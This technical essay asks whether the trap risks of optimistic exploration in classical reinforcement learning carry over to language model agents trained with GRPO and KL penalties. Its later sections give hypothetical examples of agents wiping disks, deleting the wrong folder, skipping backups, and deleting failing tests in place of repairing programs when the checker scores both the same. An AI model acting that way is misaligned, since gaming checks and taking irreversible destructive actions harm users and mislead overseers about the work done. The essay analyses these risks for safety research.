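# Whether the dangers of optimistic exploration carry over to language model agents trained by reinforcement learning

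## How optimism draws a reinforcement learner toward untried actions

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In one well-studied family of methods, the program chooses what to try next by assuming that untried actions will earn high reward. Researchers call this rule optimism in the face of uncertainty. It makes learning fast and has proven performance guarantees. It also leads to mistakes that a little caution would have avoided, which are tolerable if the program can recover from them but very bad otherwise.

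Language model agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf, now also learn by reinforcement. But they begin this training in a very different state from classical learners, and their usual training includes little that resembles the classical optimistic algorithms. Whether the danger of optimistic exploration carries over to them depends on what causes it, which is easiest to see in the classical case.

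### Basic terms

The learner, or agent, works in steps. At each step it picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. What the agent tries to maximise is the value of its policy: the expected sum of all future rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones. A reward of *r* at every step for ever has the value

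$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

Exploration means choosing an action for what it may reveal instead of for the reward it is likely to bring. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the resulting dilemma. The agent can collect rewards in the regions it already knows, or it can look for better regions, but then it gives up reward now and may never be able to return.

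Optimistic rules draw a learner toward actions whose outcomes are uncertain because it lacks knowledge, such as pressing a button that is unlabelled and that nobody has pressed yet. They do not respond to inherent randomness, such as that of a fair die, which stays unpredictable however long one studies it.

A trap is a state from which the agent cannot return to the states it could reach before. Some papers define it more narrowly. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of general-purpose learning agents, also requires that a trap give very little reward. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, which means the environment has no traps.

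Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its parameters until it predicts well, across a very large body of text, which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The pretrained model is already a policy in the sense above, since it gives every possible continuation a probability, and it reflects many human habits. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model samples several attempts at a task, which for an agent include tool calls and their results. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more probable and low-scoring ones less. Developers often also penalize drift away from the base model, the model as it stood before this stage. This basic method does not give an action a high value merely because the model has never sampled it, although some researchers add bonuses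 for novelty.

### Two optimistic algorithms

The simplest place to watch optimism at work is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, known as a multi-armed bandit. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule named UCB1, for upper confidence bound. The agent plays every machine once and from then on always plays the machine with the highest index

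$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average reward from machine *i* so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has played it, and *t* is the number of plays on all machines together. The square root is the optimism. It measures how far the true average could plausibly lie above the observed one, and the rule credits the machine with all of it.

Suppose that after a thousand plays, the agent has played machine A 900 times, averaging 0.7, and machine B 100 times, averaging 0.5. The index of A is 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82, and that of B is 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.87. The agent plays B next, despite its lower average, because it has tried B less often. The added term is purely a pull toward novelty, since it depends only on how often the agent has played each machine and not on the payoffs.

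With slot machines, optimism's pull toward untried actions is harmless, because a bad play uses up only one play and leaves the machines unchanged. Auer and colleagues prove that a machine whose true average falls short of the best by Δ receives, in expectation, at most about $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ of the first *n* plays, so a machine that is worse by 0.2 gets at most about 1,850 of the first 10,000. A learner can also explore without optimism, sometimes with better results. Auer and colleagues tested a cruder rule that usually plays the machine with the best average so far but occasionally, and less often over time, plays one at random. It nearly always beat the optimistic rules when well tuned, though it did badly when poorly tuned.

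Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, extended optimism to environments where actions affect the state as well as the reward. Their agent keeps a complete model of the environment and follows the best plan for that model. In the initial model, every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads with certainty to an invented extra state, where every action gives the maximum reward forever. When the agent first tries an action, it replaces the imagined reward with the real one. But it still assumes that the action leads to the invented state until it has recorded enough visits to estimate where the action really leads, so one disappointing result does not end its optimism about the action. The proof requires 64 billion visits for a toy problem with ten states, a ten-step horizon, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1. Versions used in practice replace the required number with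 a modest number *m*.

The algorithm is attractive because the agent never has to decide whether to explore. Its plan either takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it learns, or is near-optimal in the real environment too. Brafman and Tennenholtz use this to prove that the agent comes close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

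They acknowledge that the guarantee is limited when a wrong action may be irreversible. Suppose that in some state only one action is good and any other leads to a state of very low value. An agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell which action is good, and it may have no second chance to find it. They therefore judge a policy by what it can achieve from the worst starting state, and they call their results "primarily interesting" where every state is reachable from every other. Ten years later, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complained in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the literature treats this condition as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practice. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

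### The trap in numbers

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 has two actions. It knows that the first yields a reward of 0.7 per step forever, which gives it a value of 0.7/0.05 = 14. It has never tried the second. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so no action can be worth more than 1/0.05 = 20, and an optimistic agent assigns this maximum to the untried action. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) uses for comparison a discounted form of R-max that does the same for every state-action pair with fewer than *m* visits. Because 20 is greater than 14, the agent takes the untried action. If that action leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever, the agent loses the 14 it could have had and cannot use what it learned to recover.

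The optimistic agent does not consider how likely the trap is. An agent that weighs probabilities would give the untried action some chance *p* of being the good one, compute an expected value of 20*p*, and take the action only if that exceeds 14, so only if *p* exceeds 0.7. The optimistic agent takes the action at *p* = 0.99 and also at *p* = 0.01, where the expected value is only 0.2.

If the bad outcome is reversible, the action yields 0 once and the agent then returns to its old 0.7 a step. A failed trial is now worth 0.95 × 14 = 13.3, so failure lowers the agent's return by 0.7 instead of 14, and the agent that weighs probabilities should try the action whenever *p* exceeds about 0.1. The optimistic agent would try it too, so the two differ only when *p* is below that threshold. If the bad outcome is a trap, the same optimistic rule is ruinous for most values of *p*.

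The example also shows that when an agent does something harmful for the first time, it hasn't necessarily done so because the action was new. If the careful agent has a well-founded *p* of 0.8, it takes the untried action, since 16 exceeds 14, and one time in five it ends up in the trap. It takes that risk because it has evidence that the action is probably good, and the action's novelty plays no part in the choice.

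### Why better explorers do not escape

A theorem shows that the danger of walking into traps extends beyond R-max, a crude algorithm for small problems, to more refined explorers that are asymptotically optimal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, whichever environment it is in, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value attainable from its situation at the time. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The strong version requires the gap between these values to go to zero, while the weak version requires only that the gap's average over time go to zero.

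*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies an agent that keeps a finite list of candidate environments and acts as if it is in the most rewarding one its experience has not yet contradicted. The paper proves that, in the deterministic case, the agent eventually acts optimally, where optimal means getting the most reward possible from the state it is in by then. In the trap example, suppose the agent has two candidates, one in which the untried action gives a reward of 1 and one in which it leads to the trap. The agent assumes the first, takes the action and falls into the trap. It then removes the refuted candidate from its list and receives a reward of 0 at every step from then on. This is consistent with the theorem, because no agent could get more reward from inside the trap.

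Leike wrote in 2016 that "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal," a sentence he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. His reasoning was that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps and requires it to test all of them, since any one might contain hidden treasure.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, made this precise. They assume an agent whose guarantee covers every environment with computable probabilities, including environments that contain traps, change over time and never restart. Their one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven, is that no sequence of actions leads to a value approaching the maximum, meaning near-perfect reward for ever. Perfect reward now and then, even infinitely often, is allowed. They conclude that any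 given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible as long as some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable course of action would bring the event about with at least some minimum probability ε. For weakly optimal agents the result is a little weaker, because the situation must recur with a positive long-run frequency.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes what Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated", meaning it reaches a point after which nothing it does could destroy it.

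Suppose that an asymptotically optimal agent tries some course of action nine times in a recurring situation and then never tries it again. Consider a second environment that matches the real one exactly until the tenth trial and pays the maximum reward forever after that. This environment is computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too. But an agent that stops at nine trials never sees any difference between the two environments. In the second, it keeps passing up the maximum value for something that, by the No Heaven assumption, stays short of it, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of trials, so the agent has to try everything infinitely often. If each trial of a dangerous action has at least a 1% probability of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is below 1% by the 459th trial. The second environment plays the same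 role here as the invented state in R-max, except that R-max drops the invented state after enough visits, while an asymptotically optimal agent can never dismiss the possibility of an untested reward.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, had already constructed an agent with the strong property, named Inq, for bounded horizons, and at least two other agents have the weak one. The 2020 conclusion applies to all three, even without the No Heaven assumption. None of them inflates rewards as R-max does, so thorough exploration is enough for the disaster, whatever method produces it. Inq and an agent called BayesExp explore where they expect to learn most. The third agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it repeatedly draws one environment at random from those it still considers possible and acts as if that one were real. If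 it gives the good outcome in the trap example a probability of 1%, about one draw in a hundred sends it to the untried action, and taking that action once is enough for the disaster.

The theorem describes only what happens in the limit, so an agent could satisfy it and come to no harm for longer than anyone will run it. It applies only to agents that have the guarantee, so it does not cover a system that stops trying some things. "Incapacitated" is also a strong word for what the proof establishes. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not fit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. They defend it for an agent acting in the wider world by noting that psychiatric hospitals know even a pen gives its holder the capacity for self-destruction, so someone who has lost that capacity has lost most others too. This argument is persuasive for an agent that can move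 freely around a building, but much less so for one that its developers have confined to a sandbox from the beginning.

### The agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected value under them. It explores when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up to get it. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may eventually stop exploring. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable.

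In their example, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either never gives a reward, or gives 0 before some unknown time *i* and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to "never" and spreads the other half over the possible switching times, including 1/4 on action 1 giving a reward of 1 from the start. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are rescaled so that a steady reward of *r* has value *r*.

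If the agent never explores, it gets 0.5. If it tries action 1 once at the start and continues only if it is rewarded, its expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the trial is worthwhile. But suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every switching time up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another trial is now worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If the switch was due at step 200, the agent will get only half the available reward from then on. Stopping exploration has no benefit in this environment, which has no traps, but it can keep an agent alive where traps exist.

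The safety of an agent that weighs probabilities depends on its prior. Leike shows that a bad prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, as long as that policy keeps earning rewards bounded away from zero. The agent then never explores, and its initial bias never goes away. A prior can also be too optimistic. In the trap example, an agent that wrongly gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9 will walk into the trap as promptly as any optimist. The Bayesian agent's advantage is that, before it acts, it counts any unfavorable evidence it already has or can infer against an action.

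### Three conditions for the hazard

Optimistic exploration is dangerous only when an agent overvalues the unknown, acts on that overvaluation, and can cause outcomes that cannot be undone.

Overvaluation means that an action gets credit beyond its expected reward because the agent knows little about it. The maximum value in R-max, the square-root term in UCB1, and the reward for information in an agent that explores in order to learn all add this credit. Without it, the agent in the trap example needs a 70% chance of success before it moves.

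An inflated estimate affects behaviour only when the agent uses it to choose actions. R-max chooses every action this way, planning over its whole model, and will cross a long stretch of familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. A learner that occasionally acts at random can also take a fatal action, but not having tried that action doesn't make the learner more likely to choose it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) criticises both kinds of explorer for making no attempt to avoid danger, and adds that a coherent exploration strategy over many steps could do more harm than random actions. A plan can complete a long sequence of steps that are harmful only in combination, which random actions rarely do.

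Moldovan and Abbeel address irreversibility, which is a property of the environment rather than the learner. They keep the optimism, including the exploration bonus, but allow the agent only policies from which it could return to its starting state with a probability that the user sets in advance. Finding out whether such a policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so they use a stricter, computable test that leaves some safe states unexplored. The test also requires a usable belief about where untried actions lead. An agent that knows nothing about an action cannot tell whether it could return after taking it, so it must avoid the action or, as Cohen and colleagues propose, let a mentor try it first.

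## How reinforcement learning explores when it starts from a pretrained language model

The usual training of language models does not meet the first of the three conditions for the hazard, overvaluation of the unknown. Its algorithms learn only from outputs the model has produced, and these are mostly outputs to which the model already assigned high probability. This keeps exploration near the base model, though researchers disagree about how near, and an action can be near the base model and still be unsafe.

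### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this stage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as representative of most current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is training on tasks with an automatic check, such as maths problems with a known answer or programs with unit tests.

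For each prompt, the model samples a group of *G* rollouts, say eight. A checker scores each of them, for instance with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then gives each rollout an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is the group's standard deviation. Finally it moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

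$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to rollout $y_i$ after prompt *x*. This pushes up the probability of rollouts that beat the group's average and pushes down the rest. A clipping rule keeps any single update small.

If four of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it has an advantage of 2.65 and the seven failures have −0.38 each. If only one fails, it has an advantage of −2.65. The formula therefore responds to rarity, but unlike an optimistic algorithm, it penalizes a rare failure as strongly as it rewards a rare success. It also does so only after the model has produced the output and the checker has scored it.

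The sum in GRPO's update includes only outputs that the model sampled. GRPO has no counterpart to the square-root term in UCB1 or the imagined rewards in R-max. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) call this passive exploration, because the model finds new outputs only through the randomness of sampling from its current policy. They use the term for two related algorithms, PPO and Online DPO, and it fits GRPO for the same reason. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) contrast passive sampling with a directed search across solution strategies, which they leave to future work.

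The difference is clearest when every rollout fails. If all eight rollouts score 0, the average is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and, as Cai and colleagues point out, the prompt contributes no reward-driven change. A model under GRPO therefore samples from almost the same distribution the next time, whereas an R-max agent that had failed eight times would turn to the actions it had not yet tried often enough.

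### What happens to outputs that the model did not sample

An output that isn't sampled gets no direct update, but its probability can still change. Suppose a model has three possible answers, A with probability 0.9, B with 0.099 and C with 0.001, and a separate adjustable score for each. A group of eight samples contains seven As and one B, and B is right. If training moves each answer's score by a tenth of its summed advantages, it multiplies B's weight by 1.30 and A's by 0.77, and leaves C's unchanged. Because A had most of the probability, the weights now add up to 0.82. Rescaling them to add up to 1 raises C's probability to 0.00122. If A had been right instead, C's probability would have fallen to 0.0008.

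So C's probability rises or falls by about a fifth, depending on how the common answers did, even though the model never tried C. When the common answers do badly, the probability they lose spreads over all the other answers in proportion to what each already had, so familiar alternatives gain more than strange ones.

In a real model, different outputs also share parameters and opening tokens. A language model writes token by token, so if a rewarded rollout began by requesting administrator rights, every continuation of that beginning becomes more likely, including ones the model has never produced. Training on one prompt also changes what the model does on others. These indirect effects can make a harmful action more likely even if no rollout contained it, but they do so because the action resembles something that scored well, not because it is untried.

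They can also lower probabilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a diagnostic study with 3,000 prompts in which models trained with ordinary GRPO could no longer solve some problems that the base model could. The losses were concentrated on prompts where correct answers were too rare to appear reliably in a group of rollouts. A correct answer that appears is never scored as a failure, so the rest of the training most likely made these answers less probable indirectly.

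### Rare acts arrive by volume

Passive exploration still produces very unlikely acts if the model makes enough attempts. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance per rollout of wiping a disk, and its training runs for 1,000 steps of 512 rollouts. The chance that it does so at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{512{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.512} \approx 0.40.$$

This volume is modest. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 prompts per step, with 8 rollouts each. Over the 450 steps they report, the same act would have had a 37% chance of occurring. With ten times the 512,000 rollouts, it would have a 99% chance. The calculation assumes that the act's probability stays fixed during training, which is only approximately true, but it shows that the agent can perform the act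 without being attracted to it. The act would be just as likely if the model had already done it a thousand times, whereas an optimistic learner that regarded it as untried would seek it out early.

Testing before training gives little protection against acts this rare. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) derive a bound for correct answers that also applies to any other event. If an event doesn't occur in 8,192 independent samples, its probability could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would occur about 190 times in 512,000 rollouts. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million rollouts in which the act never occurs.

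After an act first occurs, it is reinforced only if it scores better than its group's average. If it succeeds where the other seven rollouts fail, it gets the full advantage of 2.65. In the three-answer example, one such success for C, against seven failed As, multiplies C's probability by about 1.6. An act that started at one in a million would then have a probability of about one in 600,000, and the agent would need another 600,000 rollouts on average to repeat it. An act that started at one in a thousand comes up in about every second step, so a well-rewarded one can become common within the same run. Shared parameters could speed this up where many prompts reward variants of the same act. Otherwise, how rare an act can be and still become common depends largely on the size of the run.

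### Whether training leaves the base model's support

A model's support is the set of outputs it produces with non-negligible probability under a given sampling budget. The budget matters because, as Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so strictly, no output lies outside its support. Researchers usually probe support with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large *k* shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

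Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at *k* = 128 than its trained counterpart. In the 450-step run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. Yue and colleagues had left out the KL penalty, so it cannot have limited the model.

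The base and trained models also solve mostly the same problems. Of 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the trained model failed four problems that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

With hundreds of attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 very hard questions that the base model got right on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 24 had at least one sound solution. A program is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves crossed on programming problems too. The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the evidence against expansion, though. A fall of three points over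 a whole run is small, and on MATH500, another benchmark, all six training algorithms they compared ended slightly above the base model at *k* = 256.

A model's average pass@k can stay the same even if it stops solving ten problems and starts solving ten others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the models question by question, recording whether both models, only the trained model, only the base model, or neither solved each question at least once. They allowed models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters up to 8,192 attempts per maths question and up to 2,048 on most other tasks. They halved these limits for the 14-billion-parameter model and set a limit of 256 for OLMo, which they tested only on maths.

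| Trained model | Both | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of this turnover is chance, since a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one test and miss it in the next, but chance alone would not produce a net loss in every model. The imbalance grew with longer training in a run that Wu and colleagues tracked across checkpoints. On olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. A separate comparison suggests that learning from the model's own samples is the cause. When they trained one base model on one dataset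 in two ways, imitating written solutions kept or widened the range of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

The main opposing evidence is ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning. Its developers claimed in 2025 that it expands what a model can reason about. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which confirms the claim for some tasks. One task is to colour a graph of 20 points so that no two connected points share a colour. On the first attempt, the base model solved none of these puzzles and the ProRL model solved 88%. The ProRL model solved all of them within eight attempts, whereas the base model had solved only 90% after 4,096. On another task, boxnet, the ProRL model solved 49% and the base model 35%, even with 16,384 attempts.

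The base model's curve was still rising in these cases, so they could be either expansion or a very large gain in efficiency. For most purposes the difference matters little, because an output that needs thousands of attempts is out of reach for an ordinary user. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may teach the model to combine steps that it could already do separately but rarely got right together. If so, training could also lead the model to combine familiar steps into a harmful output that the base model almost never produced.

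Later work shows larger expansion, but with outside help. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find those at the edge of a model's reach. In every round of training, they had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 of these problems, trained the model on the solutions, and then ran ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while GRPO without the teacher left it 0.5 points below. Because the new material came from the teacher, this doesn't show that sampling and scoring alone can leave the base model's support, but it does show that a model may need very little outside material.

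Plain GRPO can amplify a skill that a model shows only occasionally. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026), a model with 3 billion parameters sorted lists of words correctly 1% of the time before training and 53% after it. Q, a programming language that is rare in training data, was harder. The base model wrote valid Q 3% of the time and solved no test problems. After GRPO, it wrote valid code 89% of the time but solved only 5% of the problems. It solved 26% when the researchers added worked examples to some of the training prompts and phased them out by the end of training.

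In the Q experiment, the reward gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model first learns to write code that passes one test, which makes code that passes two tests likely enough to sample, and so on. The support can therefore expand during training to include an output that was practically unreachable at the beginning, if every step toward it scores a little better than the last.

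All these experiments used fairly small models, and most of their tasks call for a single answer, not a long series of actions. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would surpass the base model. Counting solved questions also misses new methods, because a question the base model could already solve counts as preserved even if training taught the model a different way to solve it. Yue and colleagues did find that the trained model's solutions were likely under the base model, but they checked only two problems, with 16 solutions each.

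### How coverage limits the search

Foster and colleagues explain in theoretical terms why the base model matters so much. They measure how well it covers good responses by the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the best reward after a KL penalty. The coefficient is large when the best policy relies on responses that the base model rarely gives. If the best policy gives some response a probability of one half and the base model gives it one in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000. Informally, it is the number of responses one has to draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance.

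For Online DPO they cite an earlier result that the number of responses to be scored is, in the worst case, at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. A strong penalty makes the second term small, because it keeps even the best policy close to the base model. With a weak penalty, poor coverage makes passive exploration hopelessly slow.

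A novelty bonus reduces the number of responses that need scoring, so that it no longer depends on coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that gets its candidates by sampling from the model, with or without a bonus, still needs at least about the number of samples given by the same formula, which does depend on coverage. R-max can pick an untried action because it has a list of all actions. A language model has far too many possible outputs to list, so even an optimistic algorithm needs a source of candidates, which here is the model.

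The theorem covers the worst case for a simplified class of models. It concerns the computation needed to find a near-optimal policy and sets no lower limit on the time until an agent does some particular harmful thing. Coverage can also be much better for the parts of an output than for the whole. A sequence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million, but an agent can easily find it one token at a time if it gets a signal of progress. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, exploring over several turns can make the required computation depend on this token-level coverage instead.

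### Familiar is not the same as safe

These results are fairly reassuring about dangerous actions that the base model would rarely take. A language model trained by GRPO does not press the unlabelled button just because nobody has pressed it before. If pressing it was very unlikely at the start and resembles nothing that earns reward, it will usually stay unlikely.

But many dangerous actions, including some that can't be undone, are familiar to the base model. It learned from text written by people, and people delete directories, overwrite databases, switch off failing tests and paste passwords into messages. An agent that has to free disk space can remove the wrong folder without seeking novelty. If it does so in one rollout in a thousand, it is 99% likely to have done it at least once within the first ten training steps of 512 rollouts each, and will do it about 500 times over 1,000 steps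 even if training never reinforces it.

The evidence on support has little bearing on destructive actions. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues counted correct solutions to hard problems, which are rare because they are long and a single mistake ruins them, whereas a destructive command can fit on one line. Narrowing doesn't protect against destructive actions either, because training concentrates the model on whatever scores well. If deleting a failing test scores as well as repairing the program, GRPO reinforces both, and the easier one will tend to appear more often.

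The base model brings some protection that R-max lacks. Its pretraining text is also full of backups, warnings and requests for confirmation, so a model that imitates it will often take precautions without having experienced the disasters they prevent. Its habits already reflect much of the evidence that a Bayesian agent would weigh before acting. GRPO, however, compares scores after the rollouts finish and does not weigh the risk of an action before the model takes it. If rollouts that make a backup run out of time more often than those that don't, training will make backups rarer.

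## What the KL penalty prevents and what it allows

Many developers use a KL penalty to limit how far a model drifts from the base model during training. If two outputs earn the same reward, the penalty favours the one that the base model was more likely to produce, so it discourages novelty. But an improbable action can still become common if it earns enough extra reward, and the penalty is weakest in situations unlike any in the base model's training data.

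### The policy that the penalty favours

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution *P* has moved from another distribution *Q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. It becomes large when *P* often produces outputs that *Q* almost never produces, but stays small when *P* only leaves out a small part of what *Q* produces.

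With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for output *y* and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

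where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same derivation to whole agent trajectories. If the environment responds at random, an agent can only approximate this optimum, because it controls its actions but not the environment's responses.

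Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This does not make the trained model a Bayesian agent that weighs the chance of a trap before acting. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the more cautious term "pseudo-likelihood" for the factor $e^{r/\beta}$. In this update, a high score counts as evidence for an output even if the scoring program made a mistake.

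The KL penalty adds no optimism to GRPO, because its formula has no term for how often the model has produced an output. It penalizes unfamiliar outputs and can cancel some exploration bonuses.

Suppose an agent can finish a task with or without making a backup first, and the base model is 1,000 times more likely to make one. If both ways earn a reward of 1, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of 1,000 to 1 for any β. If making the backup takes time and lowers the reward to 0.9, the formula multiplies the odds of skipping it by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. The optimal policy then favours making the backup by 368 to 1 at β = 0.1, but favours skipping it by 22 to 1 at β = 0.01.

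### How much a small budget allows

If the base model gives an output zero probability, the formula does too, however high the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the same condition in terms of the KL divergence, which is finite only if the trained policy also gives those outputs zero probability. This condition hardly constrains training, because language models give every output a nonzero probability.

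For merely improbable acts, the simplest case to work out is a KL budget, which is a cap on the total divergence. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from *q* to *p* is to scale up everything that belongs to the event by one factor and scale down everything else by another. This costs

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

nats. The table gives the highest probability that each budget can buy.

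| Budget in nats | Event that starts at one in a million | Event that starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 70% |

A budget of 1 nat is enough to make the one-in-a-million event about 95,000 times more likely, which raises its probability to about 9.5%. Making it certain takes ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The budget needed grows only with the logarithm of the event's rarity, so an event a thousand times rarer can still reach a probability of 5.9% with 1 nat.

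A penalty without a cap behaves similarly. If a one-in-a-million act earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the optimal policy chooses it about 2.7 times in a million at β = 1, 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. The formula gives the result of perfect training, which GRPO will not reach if it never samples the act. But once the model has found the act and training has begun to reward it, the penalty does little to stop it from becoming the model's usual choice.

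Some developers also replace the reference policy during training. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* analyses a procedure in which each round uses the previous round's optimal policy as the new reference. Running *m* rounds gives the same result as one round with a penalty of β/*m*. At β = 0.1, the probability of the one-in-a-million act would rise to 2.2% after the first round and 99.8% after the second, even though both rounds use the same β.

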